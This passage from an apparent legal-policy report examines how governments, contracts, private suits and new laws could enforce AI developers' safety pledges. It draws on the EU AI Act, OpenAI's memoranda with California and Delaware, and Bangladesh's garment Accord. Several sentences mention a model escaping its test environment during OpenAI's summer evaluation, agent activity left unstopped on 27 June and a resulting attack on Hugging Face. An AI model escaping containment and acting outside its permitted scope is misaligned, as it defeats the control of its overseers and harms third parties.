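The move from voluntary documents to formal requests changed the companies' legal position. A company faces no legal penalty for a vague answer in an informal talk, but the Commission can fine it under Article 101 for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. The requests do not mean that either company has broken the law. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no decision against a developer of general-purpose models. Its latest reported step under the Act was a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

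OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this means the Commission cannot act on the summer's incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they start to apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Virkkunen went further, saying the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

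The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it meant its test to be isolated from the real world, and that a model does not go on sale merely because it escapes. That argument would be weaker for any model involved that OpenAI was already selling in Europe.

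Signatories to the code agreed to assess and manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release. If the exemption covers an escape during testing, a signatory could break that promise without infringing any duty in the Act, and the Commission could not fine it for doing so.

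## The view that governments should secure pledges by agreement or contract

Supporters of agreements and contracts want governments to bargain with developers for safety pledges. A government often has something a developer wants, such as consent to a transaction or a large order for its products, and it can ask for a signed promise in exchange without waiting for legislation. Unlike the EU code, a contract can bind a developer to safety duties that no statute imposes.

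The exchange also supplies consideration (something of value given in return for a promise), which the 2023 White House commitments lacked. A state provides it by agreeing not to oppose a company's restructuring, and an agency provides it by paying for a chatbot, so a court can treat the company's safety promise as part of the bargain. Agreements also suit details that would look odd in a general law, such as who chairs one company's safety committee.

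### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. It later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose.

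OpenAI and California recorded their bargain in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October 2025. The Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring. OpenAI's side of the bargain included five undertakings on safety:

- On safety and security issues, the new corporation's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore investors' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to put this rule in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document.
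- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board. A separate contract gives it an effective right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings, and he receives any safety information that its directors receive.
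- The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk. It can even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.
- OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce the risks of AI to "teens and others".

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists eight commitments that she required before issuing a statement of no objection. They include the rule on directors and the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI must also notify her before significantly changing its corporate governance. Delaware law has her represent the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

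Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, counted 20 concessions across the two agreements. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission.

The safety undertakings mostly determine who makes decisions and whose interests they may consider. None of them requires OpenAI to run a particular test, keep its agents off the internet or follow its Preparedness Framework. The committee can stop a release, but the memorandum does not specify when it must. Workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers lost their case over a similar distinction between a power and a duty. The undertaking about teenagers is even weaker because almost any measure would satisfy it.

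### Enforcing the memorandum

Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum. They agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would resolve any dispute, and that neither could end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw on its own, as it could from an ordinary pledge.

The memorandum contains no penalty clause. If OpenAI moved the safety committee into the for-profit corporation, the Attorney General would have to sue, prove the breach and ask a judge to order OpenAI to move it back. Contract damages would be of little use because the state would have lost no money. The memorandum is also not a consent order, so OpenAI would be in contempt of court only if it lost such a case and then disobeyed the order.

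California could also argue that its agreement not to object depended on OpenAI having given it accurate information. But OpenAI has already restructured, and a judge would hesitate to undo the transaction. The nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion at the time, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and investors and employees hold much of the rest. A state bargaining over a single transaction has the most leverage before it consents.

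California did keep some leverage. Senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and the corporation must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the corporation or in the corporation's mission. The Attorney General can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense.

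California has given little public sign of relying on the memorandum since the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) does not mention it, and neither does the introduction to the state's November complaint. The memorandum leaves California free to sue under other laws, and the ones the state chose probably fit the facts better. OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and sandboxes are not in the memorandum, and the Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties.

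Under one term that could still become important, OpenAI agreed to work with the Attorney General's office before their regular meetings to ensure that the office received "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. The California Attorney General has accused OpenAI of stonewalling his subpoenas, which OpenAI denies. If OpenAI was unforthcoming in the regular meetings, California could allege a breach of the memorandum as well.

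Delaware is also investigating OpenAI and served it a subpoena a year after approving its restructuring, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

Outsiders can check some of the undertakings easily. OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director, along with Kolter, sat only on the nonprofit's board. According to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*, the company appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

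The committee's approval right is much harder to check. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, which suggests it uses its powers. But the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, and the committee's members are part-time.

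The coalition also questioned whether, before the attack, OpenAI had put its mission first. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". However, the memorandum's rule applies to directors and committee members, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told them about the earlier failures. To prove a breach, California would need records of what the directors knew and why they acted as they did.

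Members of the public can ask the Attorney General to look for those records, but the memorandum gives them no right to sue. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to evaluate whether OpenAI's governance and adherence to the memorandum were adequate, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

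### Safety terms in a purchasing contract

A government can also bargain as a customer. Suppose a city's health department wants to buy a chatbot from a developer whose framework promises outside testing. The department could attach the framework to the contract and require the developer to follow it for every model it supplies. The attached copy should be dated, because if the contract refers only to the framework "as published on the company's website", the developer may be able to change its duties by editing the page.

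The department could also require a senior executive to certify, before each new model goes into service, that the company has completed the promised tests. A certificate makes the executive check what happened, and it gives the department a specific statement to compare with the company's records. The contract should let the department see those records.

A termination clause would let the department end the contract if the developer skipped a test or issued a false certificate, without waiting for the untested model to harm a patient. The department could also charge the developer the extra cost of switching to another supplier, as American federal agencies often can when they terminate a contract for default.

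A contract does not fix a badly written framework. If the framework says that the developer "may" use outside testers, a contract that incorporates it creates no duty to use them. A clause about models supplied to the department would also not cover an experimental model that the developer tests internally, as OpenAI was doing in July. A large customer could demand wider terms, but a developer might give up a small customer rather than accept them.

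### How a false certificate creates liability

A developer that gives a false certificate to a federal agency may owe much more than a refund. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to deal with fraud by military suppliers, penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. A broken safety promise could lead to liability in the following steps:

1. An agency's contract requires outside testing of each model and a certificate that the testing took place.
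2. The developer supplies a model without the tests but certifies that it ran them.
3. The developer knows that the certificate is false, deliberately avoids finding out, or recklessly disregards the truth. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud, but an honest mistake is not enough.
4. The false statement is material, meaning that it could naturally influence the agency's decision to pay.
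5. The developer sends the agency an invoice, which is a claim for payment.

The developer can then owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 that penalty ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600. If the untested model worked well, the government and the developer might disagree about the size of the loss, because the agency would have received a usable product but not the tested one it paid for.

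Materiality is likely to be the main dispute. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the US Supreme Court called the standard "demanding" and held that labeling a requirement a condition of payment does not automatically make it material. If an agency knows that a developer skipped its tests and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the tests were not material. An agency that wants to rely on the Act therefore has to treat safety terms as important during the contract.

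The Justice Department has used the Act against contractors that misreported their cybersecurity. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, had agreed to implement federal security controls in its work for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a compliance score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The whistleblower who brought the suit on the government's behalf, as the Act allows, received $851,000.

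The case closely parallels a false safety certificate because it concerned precautions, and the government did not rely on proof that hackers had stolen anything. But the security controls came with a scoring method, so the error was easy to show. A certificate that a developer had "adequately mitigated" the risk of cyberattacks would be much harder to prove false than one stating that a named laboratory had completed a particular test.

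### Federal guidance on buying AI

Federal agencies already have instructions on what to put in AI contracts, but these do not focus on developers' safety frameworks. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy across the government, issued memorandum M-25-22. It tells agencies to protect government data, avoid depending on one supplier and ensure they can monitor how well a system performs. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety, the contract must also help the agency follow the government's own risk-management rules. The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies advertised from October 2025.

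An executive order of July 2025 went further on political bias by directing agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write those principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks the principles and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the system. The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed instructions in December 2025.

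The same structure would work for a safety framework. An agency could replace the neutrality principles with a duty to run the tests the developer promised, while keeping the deadline for repairs and the charge for decommissioning. Tests would also be easier to verify than neutrality.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A government customer may want fewer restrictions than the developer has promised. Anthropic's terms forbade using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In early 2026 the department demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

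The department argued that the law and elected officials should determine how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic replied that current AI models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI made possible.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might use to sabotage government systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other defence contractors.

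Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the wider ban and a designation under one statute, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a second statute while it considered the case. Under these provisional rulings, Anthropic could work with other federal agencies but remained excluded from Defense Department contracts.

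OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's announcement. The text it published allowed all lawful uses but barred the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those laws and policies as they stood at the time. Without that provision, the department could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the contract.

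The dispute is a serious problem for the view that governments should use their purchasing power to secure pledges. A developer that depends on government orders may lose business if it keeps a promise the government dislikes. This problem is greatest for promises that limit how customers use a model. Promises to test a model before release and to protect its weights do not restrict the buyer in the same way, and the buyer has good reason to want both.

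### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its four points focus on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the standards as voluntary and the document as a "statement of principles".

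The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. Its voluntary language suggests that the companies did not intend to make a contract, and press accounts describe no promise by the government in return. A company that falsely told customers it had completed an audit under the accord could still face a deception claim.

California's memorandum contains several of the terms that could have made the accord binding.

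| What a binding accord would have needed | How California's memorandum deals with it |
|---|---|
| Something from the government in exchange | The state agrees not to object to OpenAI's restructuring |
| Definite duties | It gives one committee specified powers and sets a deadline for a second nonprofit-only director, but is vague about risks to teenagers |
| Someone entitled to enforce it, and a court | The Attorney General can go to the San Francisco Superior Court |
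| A remedy | It specifies none, so the state would have to ask the court for an order |
| A limit on withdrawal | Neither party can end it without the other's written consent |

The government could have offered each company continued eligibility for certain federal contracts in exchange for agreeing to independent audits. A named auditor would have checked the company's compliance with its safety framework by 31 March every year and given the full report to a federal agency. The agreement could have let agencies terminate those contracts if the audit was late or the company refused to correct a failure.

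Officials would have needed legal authority for each of these terms. They could have written the audit duty into contracts that agencies already had power to sign, but they would have needed Congress to give a regulator a new power to fine companies. The audit duty would also have had little force against a company that did not want federal business.

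## The view that private parties should be able to sue

A government that obtains a promise from an AI developer may later decide not to enforce it. Officials may have other priorities, or they may want the developer to drop the promise, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. In California and New York, only the Attorney General can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Supporters of private enforcement therefore want the people who demanded a promise to be able to take the developer to court or arbitration themselves.

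The argument comes largely from labour campaigns. In 2012 Gap refused to sign a safety agreement with labour groups over its factories in Bangladesh and chose to monitor them itself. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of unions and labour groups, objected that brands had used this approach for two decades without protecting workers. The company controlled the monitoring, workers had no role in it, and there were "no binding commitments of any kind".

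### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 garment workers. Three weeks later two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a five-year agreement with clothing companies. About 200 brands eventually joined. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (Alford, 2013) lists H&M, Marks & Spencer, Tesco and Benetton among the first.

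The brands did not own the factories, so they promised to use their power as buyers. Each brand had to:

- require its suppliers to accept inspections and to make the repairs that an independent safety inspector ordered, by fixed deadlines
- negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable for its main suppliers
- stop buying from a supplier that still refused to cooperate after warnings
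- pay a share of the programme's costs, up to $500,000 a year

The inspector could not work for a brand, a union or a factory, and had to publish each report within six weeks. The unions therefore did not have to rely on the brands to learn which factories had fallen behind.

Disputes went first to a committee with equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, in which private arbitrators rather than a judge decide the case. If a brand ignored the arbitrators' decision, the unions could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce it.

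Only the parties could use this procedure. Campaign groups could sign the Accord as witnesses, which apparently gave them no right to bring a case. Factory workers could complain confidentially to the inspector, but they depended on the unions to act against a brand.

### The unions' two cases

IndustriALL and UNI began arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and another in October. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time or ensured that the suppliers could afford them. When the unions filed the second case, none of that brand's known suppliers had completed the repairs, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). Each factory still had at least one serious hazard, such as missing fire doors or sprinklers.

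In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that they had the power to hear both cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). They also ordered that the brands' names stay confidential. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a fund the unions had set up to support supply chain workers. By June 2018 both brands had met their settlement terms.

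The cases had some effect even before the settlements. In the year after the unions filed, one of the second brand's suppliers went from about half of its repairs completed to more than 90%. But many of the brand's other suppliers had still completed only near 50% of theirs in January 2018, and had serious structural and fire hazards.

Because both brands settled, the arbitrators never decided whether either had broken the Accord. A union bringing a later case would have no ruling on what a brand must do to make repairs affordable. Shoppers still do not know which two brands the unions accused. Another campaign might not get the free legal help that the unions had from Covington & Burling, a large law firm.

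The Accord's arbitration clause did not say where an arbitration would take place or which institution would run it, so the parties had to agree on both later. Alford, a law professor who supported the Accord, criticised the clause's drafting as soon as the unions had signed. The replacement Accord, which took effect in 2018, named The Hague and the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Brands and unions have kept using binding agreements since then, most recently one negotiated in November 2023, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

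### The Alliance and Wal-Mart's code of conduct

Wal-Mart and Gap stayed out of the Accord. In July 2013 they and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But the companies made their commitments to each other and no union was a party, so a union that thought Wal-Mart was neglecting a dangerous factory could not take the company to arbitration.

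Even so, the Alliance reported when it closed in December 2018 that its factories had completed 93% of required repairs. In January 2018, IndustriALL reported that 83% of the hazards found in the Accord's first inspections had been fixed. These figures do not show which scheme worked better, because they cover different dates and factories, and many factories supplied members of both. The Accord's clearer advantage was that the unions could act when a particular brand fell behind.

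Workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers had already tried to enforce a promise without such a right. The Ninth Circuit rejected their third-party beneficiary claim in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009) because Wal-Mart had a right to inspect the factories but no duty to do so. The workers had alleged that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced and that inspectors came under pressure to write favourable reports. Judge Gould's opinion took these allegations as true, as courts do on a motion to dismiss, and still upheld the dismissal.

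The workers' three other theories also failed. They argued that Wal-Mart was their joint employer, but it did not control their daily work. They argued that it had monitored factories negligently, but the court held that any inspections were "gratuitous" and created no duty to protect the workers. They also argued that Wal-Mart had profited unjustly from their mistreatment, but the court found the connection between the company and the workers too remote.

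The Accord avoided these problems because the unions were parties to it and it stated that each brand "shall require" its factories to make repairs. An AI developer could cite *Doe v. Wal-Mart* to argue that voluntary testing creates no duty to the public. But the comparison is weaker on negligence, because it was Wal-Mart's suppliers that allegedly mistreated the workers, while an AI developer itself builds and runs the model that causes harm.

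### What an AI campaign would lack

A garment worker can see that a fire exit is locked and tell her union. The Accord built on this by requiring safety committees at supplier factories, with workers as at least half the members. Most of the people a dangerous AI model would put at risk have never been inside the company that built it. The company's employees may know that a test was skipped, but they have no union like those in the garment industry to enforce a safety agreement.

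The Accord's inspectors could also apply established building, fire and electrical safety standards. Experts have no equally settled standard for judging whether a developer has properly tested a model's hacking ability, so the parties would have more to dispute in arbitration.

AI developers would probably resist such an agreement more than the brands did. The brands promised to police other companies and could move their orders if a factory refused to cooperate, whereas a developer would be giving outsiders a say over its own research and releases. The brands also signed weeks after a disaster that killed more than a thousand people making clothes for Western shops, and no AI incident has put developers under similar pressure.

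Organised customers could supply some of what is missing. If a group of hospitals agreed to buy a developer's models together, their contract could include the safety terms that a government buyer might demand, appoint an independent inspector and send disputes to arbitration. The hospitals would have standing to bring a case and could threaten to buy from another developer. But they would protect the public only indirectly, and they might settle a dispute over a skipped test in return for a discount.

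### What investors must prove

Investors who lose money because a company misled them can already sue under American securities law. They do not need a contract that contains the safety pledge. In the most common kind of suit, under a federal regulation called Rule 10b-5, an investor must prove five things:

1. The company made a false or misleading statement, or left out a fact that its statements needed in order not to mislead.
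2. The fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important.
3. The company knew that it was misleading investors or was reckless about it.
4. The investor relied on the statement when buying or selling. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume this because the market price reflects public information.
5. The deception caused the investor a financial loss.

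Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how much can depend on the last of these. In May 2022 he posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. In March 2026 a San Francisco jury found that this post and another misled investors. The judge later set aside the finding on the second post because investors had not proved that it caused their losses. The shareholders' lawyer estimates that the remaining finding could cost Musk $2.6 billion, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). In November Musk asked an appeals court to overturn it, disputing causation and reliance.

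A false safety statement could lead to the same kind of suit. Suppose a publicly traded AI developer announces that outside experts test every model before release, although its managers know that no outsider has tested the latest one. A newspaper reveals this and the share price falls from $75 to $60. Someone who bought at $75 after the announcement could sue for the part of the $15 fall that the revelation caused.

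If the share price did not move, an investor would have no claim, however dangerous the model was. Investors might not care about the missing tests, or might even welcome an earlier release. Any compensation would go to shareholders, not to people the model had harmed. Investor suits can discourage a company from lying about its precautions, but they do not require it to take precautions.

Investors have an easier case over a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement, the document the company files before the sale. They do not have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or, usually, that they read it. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the shares to fall. Section 11 does not cover a safety framework published only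 on a company's website, although a false statement there could still support a suit under Rule 10b-5. Under either law, courts often reject claims over vague statements.

### The AI companies' plans to sell shares

Investors can already sue Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, which have been listed for years. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, listed in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and applied to list on Nasdaq. In November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which could raise up to $64.4 billion. It planned to start trading on 19 November, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. In May, CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that OpenAI also expected to go public in 2026.

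Anthropic's filing contains warnings that would help it defend such a suit. It told investors that its systems' outputs "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). It also warned that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO*. An investor could hardly claim that Anthropic had hidden these risks. But a general warning would not excuse a false statement that the company had completed a particular test.

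A stock market listing gives plaintiffs' lawyers a financial reason to compare a developer's safety claims with its conduct, because they can bring one case on behalf of thousands of shareholders and take part of the proceeds. It also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to make those claims vaguer.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk has also tried to enforce an AI company's founding promises. He gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed from their leadership roles and OpenAI's restructuring undone.

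Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When someone gives property on trust for a charitable purpose, the recipient must use it for that purpose, but an ordinary donation does not necessarily create a trust. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether Musk's donations had done so "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reported that if there was no trust, Musk would have had no right to challenge the restructuring.

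In January 2026 the judge allowed Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment to go to trial, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). Musk dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, according to Mekelburg and Burnson's *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (2026). That left the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

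On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counted from when he knew or should have known that he could sue. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019, and the jury found that Musk knew of the conduct by 2021. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

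The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise, as the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported. The jury also did not settle OpenAI's argument that Musk's donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. Musk said he would appeal.

The time limit could cause similar trouble for anyone enforcing a safety pledge. A developer might weaken its framework in several small steps over five years. A plaintiff who sued after the first step might struggle to show a serious breach, while one who waited for the last might miss the time limit.

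Even so, the trial made public hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes, along with entries from Brockman's diary. It also produced Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's requests to delay a model. Few other plaintiffs could have paid for a case on this scale, and Musk had his own reasons for bringing it, since he owned a competing AI company.

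## Critics who want stronger law and critics who want less

Consumer-protection suits, laws that require a company to follow its own policy, and contracts can make a company keep its promises, but they cannot ensure that it promises enough. Some critics therefore want the law to set the standard. Others think that states should not regulate frontier AI, or that forcing a company to publish its safety policy violates its freedom of speech.

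### The case for a standard set by law

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left OpenAI's board in November 2023, after it dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. In The Economist in May 2024, they concluded from their time on the board that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

A law that holds developers to their own policies does not remove that pressure. Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new biological weapon without human help. A model that could coach a biology student through making a known weapon would fall below that threshold. The developer could release it without extra safeguards and still comply with SB 53, so even an attorney general who enforced the framework perfectly could not stop the release.

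California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have given the state a way to object.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed unless the company's own framework forbids it |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the framework promises |
| Wording of the safety document | Specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it | No required level of detail |
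| Shutdown | Ability to shut the model down fully, in place before training | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |

SB 53 kept the published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but dropped the duties that applied regardless of what the company had chosen to promise.

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to very large models. A better objection is that SB 1047, unlike SB 53, would have required courts to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, which could be hard because experts disagree about how much a given model would help someone make a weapon.

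A legislature could combine the two methods, as OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would do for monitoring. A legal minimum for thresholds would deal with the biological-weapons example without making a judge assess every risk from scratch.

### Britain's unkept promise to legislate

The British government said it would go further than laws that hold developers to their own policies. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within about a year to give legal force to the voluntary agreements under which developers let the government test their models.

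In 2025 ministers postponed the plan in favour of a broader AI bill that would also cover copyright. By autumn 2026 they had introduced neither. The promises that companies made at Bletchley Park and Seoul therefore remain voluntary in Britain, and no law there specifically requires developers to let the government test a model before release.

### Federal bills that would set a minimum

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They later split it up, and its rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

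The FRONTIER Act would keep SB 53's requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. But a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had complied. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

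The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would assess whether the company's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which covers only whether a company did what it promised. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves the technical detail to verifiers and can adapt as practice changes.

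In the biological-weapons example, a verifier could report that the developer had set its threshold too high, but it is less clear what would happen next. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The summary describes no such automatic step for a framework that is inadequate but does not threaten imminent catastrophe.

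The verifiers would also have little to lose from a careless assessment. The U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would shield them from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Because the developer hires the verifier, keeping verifiers honest would depend mostly on the government's power to license them.

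Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter bill in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them.

None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte.

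### The case against state rules

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a demanding rule in one state can in practice govern the whole country. Voters in Texas have no say in what California's legislature requires. If several states pass different rules, the developer has to satisfy all of them, which is harder for a small company than for Google. Catastrophic risks also cross state borders, which makes them an obvious subject for Congress.

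In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained of "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

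The administration has opposed even laws that let companies write their own rules. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader, a Republican, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

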